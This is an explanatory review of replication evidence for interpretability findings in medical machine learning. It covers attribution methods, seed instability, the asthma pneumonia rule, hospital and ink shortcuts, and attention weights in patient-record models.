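# Replication record of interpretability findings in clinical machine learning

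## What an explanation of a medical model claims, and what it means to replicate it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Medical models take X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides or patient records and return a diagnosis or a risk estimate. The explanations come as coloured pictures, rankings of blood tests, numbers from inside the network, or clinical ideas such as "bone spur". Since about 2015, researchers have published many of these explanations as results in their own right. An interpretability finding is a published claim about what a trained model relies on or represents. Because such claims are empirical, other researchers can try to replicate them, and the results so far have been mixed.

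What counts as a replication depends on what the finding claimed, which is often less clear than it looks. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a frontal chest X-ray. They trained it on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. On 420 test images it reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.435, compared with an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. The network's predictions were accompanied by heat maps, also known as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input credited with a prediction. In one example, a radiologist wrote in the caption that the model correctly detected disease in the left lower and right upper lobes. The paper includes several such maps but reports no test of them.

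Most people would sum up that picture as "the model looks at the lungs". The network only computes a number from pixel values, so the sentence is shorthand, and it can stand for at least four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | A result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Map claim | The heat map reflects what this network computes | The map hardly changes after someone replaces the network's learned weights with random ones |
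| Model claim | This network uses the lungs | The output hardly changes when someone alters the lungs and nothing else |
| Training claim | Networks trained this way use the lungs | A second network, from the same data and recipe but a new random seed, relies on something else |
| Disease claim | The lungs carry the sign of the disease | The supposed sign does not go with the disease in patients elsewhere |

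The map claim is about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. This claim can be false even when the model claim is true, because a network that does use the lungs may still have a poor map.

Doctors already knew the disease claim in the pneumonia example, which is why the picture is reassuring. Such a claim matters more when researchers use an explanation to discover something, such as a new warning sign in a scan. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* that if the explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, both the model and that method must capture the process that generated the data. An error in either one alone can produce a false discovery.

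### How the methods assign credit

Four explanation methods recur in the medical literature. Each produces a feature attribution, which scores how much each input, such as a pixel or a blood test, contributed to a prediction. Grad-CAM differs in that it scores regions of an image instead of single pixels.

The oldest of the four is the gradient heat map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear approximation will do, and its weights are the slopes of the score $S_c$ for diagnosis $c$:

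$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I_0}$$

The bright pixels in a gradient saliency map are those where a tiny change would move the score most, which are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input $x$, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although only $x$ could have raised the output. Similarly, a patch of lung could come out dark if it is so plainly diseased that the score has levelled off.

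Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets its full credit of 1. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but they also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero credit whatever the network does with it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. This is a drawback for chest X-rays, where air-filled lung is dark.

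Grad-CAM works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average slope of the diagnosis score with respect to its cells, add the grids up and set negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

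Here $y^c$ is the score for diagnosis $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so regions that counted against the diagnosis do not appear on the map. The CheXNet maps came from class activation mapping, a predecessor that Grad-CAM generalises. The Grad-CAM map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, and software stretches it over the image. A warm patch "on the lower lobe" can therefore also cover a good deal of rib and heart border.

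SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule for sharing costs among the members of a group. Reveal the inputs to the model one at a time, note how far the prediction moves when input $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order $\pi$ of the $n$ inputs:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B^\pi_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B^\pi_i)\big]$$

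$B^\pi_i$ is the set of inputs revealed before input $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v$ of a set is the model's expected output given only the inputs in that set. The scores sum to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. An image has too many possible orders to compute them all, so software approximates the scores.

Integrated gradients and SHAP both divide a model's whole output among its inputs, but they can still disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which sets the output. The averaging rule behind SHAP gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, even though the function is fully known. Two heat maps of one X-ray can therefore differ without either containing a mistake.

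It is easy to mistake a pattern in an attribution map for a fact about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. In a retinal image, the method assigned positive credit around the rims of the lesions and negative credit inside them, which they took to indicate that the network focuses on the lesion boundary. That may be right, but the same paper reports that no empirical check they could think of could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method.

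### Four ways to check a finding again

*Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) sorts replications by how much the second study differs from the first. The least demanding kind is rerunning the same code on the same data with the same random seeds, which should produce identical numbers. This catches programming errors and makes fraud harder, but it cannot show whether a heat map is faithful, because an unfaithful map will also reproduce perfectly.

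In a retraining test, researchers train the model again with another random seed or data order and check whether the explanation stays the same. This tests the training claim directly and belongs to what Colliot and colleagues call statistical reproducibility. An external test checks the model or the finding on patients from another hospital or study. Colliot and colleagues count this as conceptual reproducibility, the kind that gives a finding the most support.

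Their scheme has no obvious place for the intervention test, which changes the supposed cue while holding the rest of the input fixed and measures the change in the model's output. For example, a researcher can paint out the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray and check whether the predicted probability of pneumonia changes. This is the most direct test of the model claim. But as Sundararajan and colleagues noted early, an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

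A finding can pass several of these tests and still be false. Colliot and colleagues illustrate this with the well-replicated result that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is smaller in Alzheimer's disease. They imagine an artifact that is systematically present in the scans of Alzheimer's patients and distorts the measured volumes. Every replication would have reproduced it.

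### Why accuracy can stay put while the explanation moves

Suppose two blood tests rise and fall together almost perfectly. A model can put all its weight on either test, or split it evenly between them, and make nearly the same predictions. All three weightings fit the training data about equally well, so the random seed can determine which one the model learns.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how often the ranking of inputs changes between models on a standard breast cancer dataset. They trained 50 tree-based models and ranked the inputs by SHAP. Two size measurements, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, correlated at 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one of the two was clearly more important, so correlation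 alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable. Each new seed also changed which patients were in the test set, which inflates these figures. With the test set fixed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

They also proved that no way of ranking inputs can avoid the problem entirely. If two equally good models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders of importance, any ranking that is faithful to each model and includes every input must reverse that pair between them. They propose averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more models and reporting ties instead of ranking inputs that the data cannot separate.

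A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built ten versions of a retinal model that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The models' performance varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The study included no heat maps, but if the models process images differently, a faithful heat map of one is weak evidence about the other nine.

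For heat maps themselves there is a retraining test by Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*. They retrained a CheXNet-style network to detect fluid in the lungs, with accuracy steady at about 76%, and asked whether a simple classifier could tell which of two retrained networks an explanation came from. A consistency of 1 means it could only guess, and 0 means it always could. SHAP scored 0.33 and integrated gradients 0.17, which works out to the classifier being right roughly 83% and 92% of the time. This is a strict measure. A classifier can pick up slight, regular differences that no radiologist would care about, so a low score doesn't mean that the credit moved from the lungs to the shoulder. (The abstract sets the 33% beside 94% for an older kind of model, the support vector machine, but that figure comes from handwritten digits.)

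Later work has made it harder to tell whether disagreement between explanations comes from the models or the explanation method. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (Poudel and Veksler, 2026) compared three lung CT models whose predictions correlated at about 0.99 but whose explanations correlated at 0.25 or less. However, the models had different architectures, and the explanations all came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of an image. Poudel and Veksler report no repeat run of LIME on a single model, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. Caraker and colleagues ran such a control for SHAP. Repeating the calculation on one fixed neural network made 11% of input pairs unstable, compared with 87% across retrained networks, so most of the instability in that case came from the models.

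Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray networks at an early and a later stage of training, using only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages. They measured the overlap between the regions highlighted at each stage, where 1 means identical regions. With one method related to Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 scored highest, at 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With another, DenseNet201 led by 0.69 to 0.64. They describe the reversal as "complete", but only the top two networks swapped places, and ResNet50V2 came last both times. The study compares stages of training instead of seeds, but it is enough to show that a claim that a model's explanations are stable is incomplete unless it names the explanation method.

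A coarse claim, such as that a model uses the lungs, may replicate even when a finer one, such as that it uses a particular spot in the left lower lobe, does not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that correlations computed over whole image regions stayed stable across training seeds, even though attribution maps can vary from seed to seed.

### True explanations of bad models

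A correct explanation can also reveal a flaw in the model. Some skin-lesion photographs include ink marks that a surgeon drew around a suspicious mole. The ink is a spurious marker, meaning that it correlates with the diagnosis but is not a sign of the disease. If a network relies on the ink, a faithful heat map will highlight it. The map claim and the model claim are then both true, but the network is unfit for use on unmarked skin.

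Ordinary accuracy testing won't reveal that a model relies on the surgeon's ink, and the reliance may even raise its score. D'Amour and colleagues observe that the surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the best-scoring model on such data would have to use the ink. Retraining won't reveal the problem either, because using the ink improves the score whatever the random seed. An explanation that stays the same across retrained models therefore shows only that the fault recurs. An external test on unmarked lesions would find it, as would an intervention test that adds or removes the ink.

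These distinctions also matter outside medicine. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If that evidence includes an interpretability finding, the finding's weight depends on which claim someone has tested. A developer who explains one version of a model and then releases a further-trained version is relying on the training claim, even if the safety case doesn't mention it.

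### Why a list of cases gives no failure rate

In most of the best-known cases in this field, either an explanation exposed a flaw in a model or a later study contradicted the explanation. These cases are probably not a representative sample. Contradicting a famous result makes a better paper than confirming it, and explanations that nobody rechecks never enter the record. We don't know how strong this selection is, but unchecked explanations are probably common. Elangovan and Ting cite a survey in which one in three studies of explanation methods relied on anecdotal evaluation alone. Counting the contradicted cases therefore can't give a failure rate, because there is no known total to divide by. The cases can still show that a kind of failure happens, how it happens, and which test caught it.

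Estimating a rate requires choosing a sample first and then testing everything in it. Caraker and colleagues did this for one narrow question, whether SHAP rankings flip when a model is retrained, and found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They regard that as a lower bound because their survey had limited power to detect milder cases. Since the rate counts datasets and covers only one method, it can't be converted into the share of published medical explanations that are wrong.

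## 2015 to 2021: the asthma rule, hospital markers, surgical ink and rulers

The best-known examples of medical models relying on the wrong thing date from these years. People often cite them together, but the evidence for them varies widely.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The model scored patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, and a hospital that followed the model might have sent home people who needed hospital care.

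The model works by addition. It computes the log odds of death, where $p$ is the probability of dying, as a sum of separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that depends on a single input, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ depends on a pair of inputs. A doctor can plot every curve and read off how much a given age or blood test result adds to the risk. The plots show the model itself, so there is no separate explanation method that could misdescribe it. The asthma term was negative, and Caruana and colleagues pointed out that an expert could set it to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

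The model's readability did not reduce its accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics.

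The claim that this model treats asthma as protective is therefore about as secure as a claim about a model can be. However, the asthma curve alone overstates how much the model's score falls for a patient with asthma. Another input counts how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, a patient has. Asthma therefore affects the score through two curves, and on the second, having no other disease lowers the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues do not report the combined effect.

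Caruana and colleagues trace the rule to a mid-1990s project based in Pittsburgh that compared ways of predicting pneumonia deaths. One method, which learned if-then rules, produced a rule that asthma means lower risk. According to the 2015 paper, asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules, but nobody could inspect them for similar patterns, so the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

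The papers from the 1990s support only part of this account. For the rule learner, Caruana and colleagues cite *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which prints two sample rules, one about young patients with adequate blood oxygen and one about very low blood pressure. Asthma appears only in its list of inputs. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the same 14,199 patients and did not report an asthma rule either. Its rule learner produced 738 rules, so the asthma rule may well have been among those not printed. Caruana co-authored the 1997 paper and was in a position to know. Still, the 2015 paper's account of the original discovery is a recollection, though the paper does provide direct evidence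 of the pattern, because its new model found it again. The new model used the same patients and the same split into training and test data, so this was a reanalysis and not an external test.

The evidence for the intensive-care explanation is much weaker. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how often asthma patients went to intensive care, how soon doctors treated them, or how ill they were on arrival. None of the model's 46 inputs records intensive care, so the asthma curve would look the same whatever the reason for the lower death rate. The model also gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but said someone would have to investigate before editing those terms.

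The explanation has also shifted slightly in later accounts. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The abstract of another talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, likewise attributes the lower risk to both quick and aggressive treatment. The difference matters for the safety argument. Sending these patients home would be dangerous if intensive care kept them alive, but it might be less dangerous than the story implies if some of their lower risk was real because they arrived earlier in the illness. The database may also have distorted the comparison, because it stored normal findings and missing ones as the same zero. The "no asthma" group therefore includes patients whose records never mentioned asthma.

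Testing the explanation would require data on treatment and on severity at arrival, for patients with and without asthma. The Pittsburgh group had some of this in a second dataset. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, studied 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. They counted death, severe complications, and intensive-care admission for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock as bad outcomes, so successful intensive care could not make a patient look low-risk. Their rule learner produced 35 rules from 22 variables, and none of the variable names refers to asthma. This is consistent with the intensive-care explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the training set had 1,601 patients and a rule learner can easily miss a pattern in a small subgroup. The study also aimed to find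 the best predictor, not to explain any one input.

Researchers had described the general danger long before 2015. Ambrosino and colleagues listed as their first limitation that the database held only hospital patients, so any model built from it assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would do equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and explained that the ideal check, assigning patients to home or hospital at random, would be unethical. Whatever made the asthma patients safer, the lasting lesson of the case is that a model trained on deaths under existing care predicts deaths under that care, and doctors who use it to change the care can't assume that its predictions still hold.

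In 2015, Caruana and colleagues wrote that a neural network had beaten logistic regression by a wide margin on one dataset, 0.86 to 0.77, but this comparison looks less solid next to the earlier papers. The figures match the 2005 results of Cooper and colleagues, in which logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but only 0.774 with 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of selecting variables had caused the drop. The readable rules scored 0.851 on the same patients, which was not significantly different from the network's 0.863, so using them instead of the network would have lowered the score very little.

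The 2015 paper says that the neural network had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, whereas Caruana's 2017 slides say "probably". "Probably" is more accurate, because neither account reports an intervention test. Such a test would have been easy, since the 1997 network took asthma as an input that could be switched on and off for each patient. The 2005 paper, which Caruana also co-wrote, estimated that following a neural network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. The estimate assumed that patients would have the same outcome at home as in hospital. Of the 394 test patients for whom the network would have recommended home treatment, 132 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

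### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The asthma study included no tests outside its original set of patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran external tests on the same kind of network as CheXNet. They trained one version on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) X-rays used for CheXNet, one on 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both sets. They used a third set, 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, only to test the pneumonia networks.

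| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly worse on outside X-rays in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital and tested on X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so these two comparisons could easily have missed a real drop.

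The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of images from the two, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image puts most of the pneumonia cases near the top. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule, which ignores the lungs entirely, gets an AUC of 0.861.

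The labels differed partly because most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software used at Mount Sinai also counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

A network can exploit this gap only if it can distinguish the hospitals, so Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers discovered why only by inspecting the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked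 white.

These results show that the information is available in the images. Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia network uses it by changing the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall. In one set, both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. In the others, they shifted the cases towards one hospital, up to a rate of 9.9% there and 0.1% at the other. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Shifting the cases towards NIH had a similar but smaller effect, with scores of 0.849 and 0.683 in the most extreme set.

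This is strong evidence that networks trained this way learn to use the hospital when it predicts the label, and that this inflates their scores on test images from the same hospitals. It is less certain that this makes them worse elsewhere, because the Indiana scores of 0.732 and 0.641 have wide, overlapping confidence intervals. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network, although those intervals also overlap.

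People tend to remember the heat maps, but the maps support much weaker conclusions. Zech and colleagues made them for the network that identifies hospitals, not for those that detect pneumonia. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and computed how strongly each cell pointed to NIH. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. To get a picture with a clear focus, the researchers then subtracted the average and showed only the parts that stood out. In several examples, the part that stood out was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

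The heat map that highlighted the metal token came from a different network than the one trained to detect pneumonia, so it does not show that the pneumonia model looked at the token instead of the lungs. Zech and colleagues write in their caption only that models *can* use such features when they are correlated with the disease. They also write that the networks did not need the token, since most parts of the image revealed the hospital. Even that needs some caution, because each cell deep inside such a network also draws on pixels well outside its own patch, so a cell over the lung may be responding to the token in the corner. Nobody in the study covered the token and measured the change in the pneumonia score, which would have tested whether the pneumonia model relied on it. The same kind of marker came up again in COVID-19 X-rays two years later.

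The finding that the model relied on hospital identity therefore does not depend on the heat maps. Removing the token would not fix the problem, because the model could still identify the hospital from scanner type, image processing or compression.

### Surgical ink on skin lesions

Researchers tested the effect of surgical ink by changing the suspected cue itself. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They photographed each lesion with and without ink from the violet marker that surgeons use, then made a third set of images by cropping the ink out. They ran the images through a network approved for sale in Europe as a medical device.

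| Images | Melanomas caught (sensitivity) | Moles correctly cleared (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped away | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores. False alarms rose from 17 of the 107 moles to 58, while the network caught one more melanoma. Because each lesion was compared with itself, differences between patients can't explain the change. The hospital study lacked this kind of intervention test. The test was also run on a commercial product rather than a laboratory model, and it makes the claim about the model convincing.

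The AUC fell far less than the specificity did. The AUC depends only on how the network ranks the lesions, whereas specificity depends on how many benign moles score below a fixed threshold. If ink raises nearly all the scores, many moles cross the threshold while most melanomas still rank above them. The network still responded to the lesion and ranked melanomas well, but the same threshold now produced more false alarms for patients with marked moles.

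Specificity was 97.2% on the cropped images, well above the 84.1% on the unmarked images. If cropping had only removed the ink, the two figures should have been about the same. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change could have helped the network. The comparison between marked and unmarked photographs is therefore more reliable evidence of the ink's effect.

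Winkler and colleagues also made gradient heat maps, which linked the blue markings to the false alarms. The heat maps agree with the intervention, but the intervention is stronger evidence because a gradient map can't show how many moles would cross the threshold.

The study covers one network and only 23 melanomas, so the true sensitivity without ink could lie anywhere from 79% to 99%. It cannot establish why the network responds to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training images of melanomas may have contained more markings than those of moles. This is plausible, since surgeons mark lesions they intend to remove, but the training data are proprietary. The study also does not show that other skin cancer networks share the problem, which would require testing networks with different training data.

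### Rulers

The claim that skin cancer models associate rulers with malignancy goes back to a passing remark by Narla and colleagues in 2018 about one network. Rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in their photographs, and they wrote that their algorithm had inadvertently learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. This is plausible, because dermatologists are more likely to measure a lesion that looks worrying. But an image with a ruler may also score high because the lesion itself looks dangerous. Testing whether the ruler raises the score requires comparing images of the same lesion with and without one.

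Winkler and colleagues ran that kind of test with scale bars in a study published in 2021. As Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2022), it found a bias from rulers about as strong as the one from ink. The study also found no statistically significant difference between rulers added to the image digitally and real rulers on the skin, which makes the experiment much easier to repeat. The result supports the 2018 remark, but it concerns a different network, so it remains uncertain whether Narla's own algorithm relied on rulers, and how strongly.

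In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues removed the lesions from skin images, trained networks on what was left, and found that the networks could still classify the images better than chance. This is disturbing, but it shows only that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis. It doesn't show that rulers are the source, and some of the information could be legitimate, such as sun damage in the surrounding skin. More importantly, a network that never sees a lesion has to use the background, while a network that sees the whole image may rely on the background very little. The paired photographs are therefore better evidence of what a particular network does.

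Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei then tried to remove the bias. The original network and its training data are proprietary, so they built a biased network of their own. They took a public collection of 35,574 skin images, deleted every image of a harmless lesion with ink on it, and added 20 altered copies of each inked melanoma, so that every inked lesion in the training set was cancerous. They made a second training set the same way for rulers, with 18 copies instead of 20. For testing, they used Winkler's 130 lesions and pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs, because the scale-bar study's images were not available.

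Both methods attach a second classifier to the network's internal features and train it to detect the ink or the ruler. "Learning Not to Learn" reverses the sign of the second classifier's error signal as it passes back into the main network, which trains the main network to remove information that would help detect the ink. "Turning a Blind Eye" trains the main network to produce features that lead the second classifier to assign equal probability to each answer. A hybrid combines both methods. Each figure below is an average AUC over six training runs with different random seeds.

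| Training method | No ink | Ink | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method for ink recovered a little under two thirds of the loss from ink, and the best method for rulers recovered about three quarters of the loss from rulers. "Learning Not to Learn" did best on ink but worst on rulers, and its lead over the hybrid on ink was smaller than the variation between seeds. All the methods need someone to label the ink or rulers in every training image, so they can only remove a marker that somebody has already noticed.

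Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei describe the drop under ordinary training as replicating Winkler's findings. The effect persisted on average across six retrained networks, whereas Winkler had tested a single commercial one. But they had tuned the training data to produce a bias of about that size. They therefore replicated the finding that a network will rely on ink if every inked lesion in its training data is cancerous, but their dataset can't show how often ordinary training data produce the same reliance.

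In an earlier, less successful attempt at removal, Bissoto and colleagues tried in 2020 to remove seven kinds of artefact at once and concluded that "Learning Not to Learn" was not ready for this use. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the seven classifiers may have interfered with one another, and note that the 2020 study never tested them separately. Their results partly support the objection, because single classifiers helped in the rigged setting.

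They also trained networks on the original, unrigged data and tested them on five outside image sets. Removing only the information about camera type worked best overall, better than also removing information about ink or rulers. The outside images may contain few rulers or ink marks, so the experiment can't rule out a problem with either, but the results don't suggest that they were the main obstacle to using these networks on other clinics' photographs.

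## 2016 to 2024: attention weights in patient records and tissue slides

Heat maps such as Grad-CAM come from a separate calculation, which can misrepresent the network. Attention weights seemed to avoid this problem because the network computes them to make its prediction. Researchers used these weights to explain predictions from patient records, and later to show which tissue had led a model to its diagnosis.

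### How attention combines hospital visits

Patients differ in how many hospital visits they have had, but the last layer of a network needs an input of fixed size. Attention produces one by taking a weighted average. The network turns each visit $j$ into a list of numbers $v_j$ and also computes a relevance score $s_j$. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then adds up the weighted visits:

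$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The prediction depends only on the summary $c$. Suppose a patient has had three visits and, for simplicity, each $v_j$ is a single number that raises or lowers a heart failure score.

| Visit | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion removed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
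| Normal heart scan | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

Nearly all of the 0.56 score comes from the irregular heartbeat, but a chart of the attention weights would make the skin visit look like the main reason for it. The chart also would not show that the scan lowered the score, because attention weights are never negative.

Deleting the skin visit raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and the score to 1.25. The skin visit added 0.06 to the sum, but its presence lowered the score by 0.69 because it took weight away from the heartbeat visit. Its measured influence therefore depends on whether the tester keeps the weights fixed.

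Attention weights are also harder to interpret if the network mixes the visits before weighting them. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, so the value for one visit may largely reflect another. Suppose the three values are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The weights in the table give a score of 1.95, and the same weights in reverse order give 2.05. As log odds, these scores correspond to probabilities of 87.5% and 88.6%. Two charts that highlight opposite ends of the record would then accompany almost the same prediction.

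### RETAIN and heart failure

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a model that avoids much of this. It predicts a diagnosis of heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded over the previous 18 months. They built and tested it on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, all from the US health system Sutter Health. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights. The visits themselves pass through a linear step that never mixes them, so the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ has a simple formula:

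$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot E_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the code appears at that visit, and $E_k$ is the list of numbers learned for the code. The second set of weights, $\beta_j$, has one weight for each entry in that list ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry), and $W$ is the final layer. The result corresponds to the last column of the table above, not to the column of attention weights. Choi and colleagues stated that the visit weight alone shows which visit was influential "but not why".

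RETAIN's AUC was 0.871, the same as an ordinary recurrent network's and well above the 0.790 of a logistic regression that used only counts of codes. The evidence for its explanations was much weaker, because it came from a single patient who had skin problems first and heart problems later. The model put this patient's risk of heart failure at 24.7%, and the skin codes contributed little to that prediction. The risk fell to 9.0% when Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, and to 21.7% when they instead added two heart drugs to the original record.

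These small intervention tests show that the model's output for this patient depended on the order of events, but they can't show how often the contribution charts pick out the right codes. Choi and colleagues also took the second result to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. As with the asthma rule, though, a pattern in existing records doesn't show what changing treatment would do.

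The formula also treats the weights as fixed, although every code helps determine them through the recurrent networks. A code's full effect can therefore differ from its listed contribution, as with the deleted skin visit.

### The dispute over hospital notes

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the general assumption that inputs with large attention weights are responsible for a model's output. It cited RETAIN among the papers claiming that attention makes models interpretable, but didn't test it. Its main model was a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions before weighting the words, so the representation of each word already includes information from other words. RETAIN avoids this mixing by applying its weights to inputs that haven't yet been combined.

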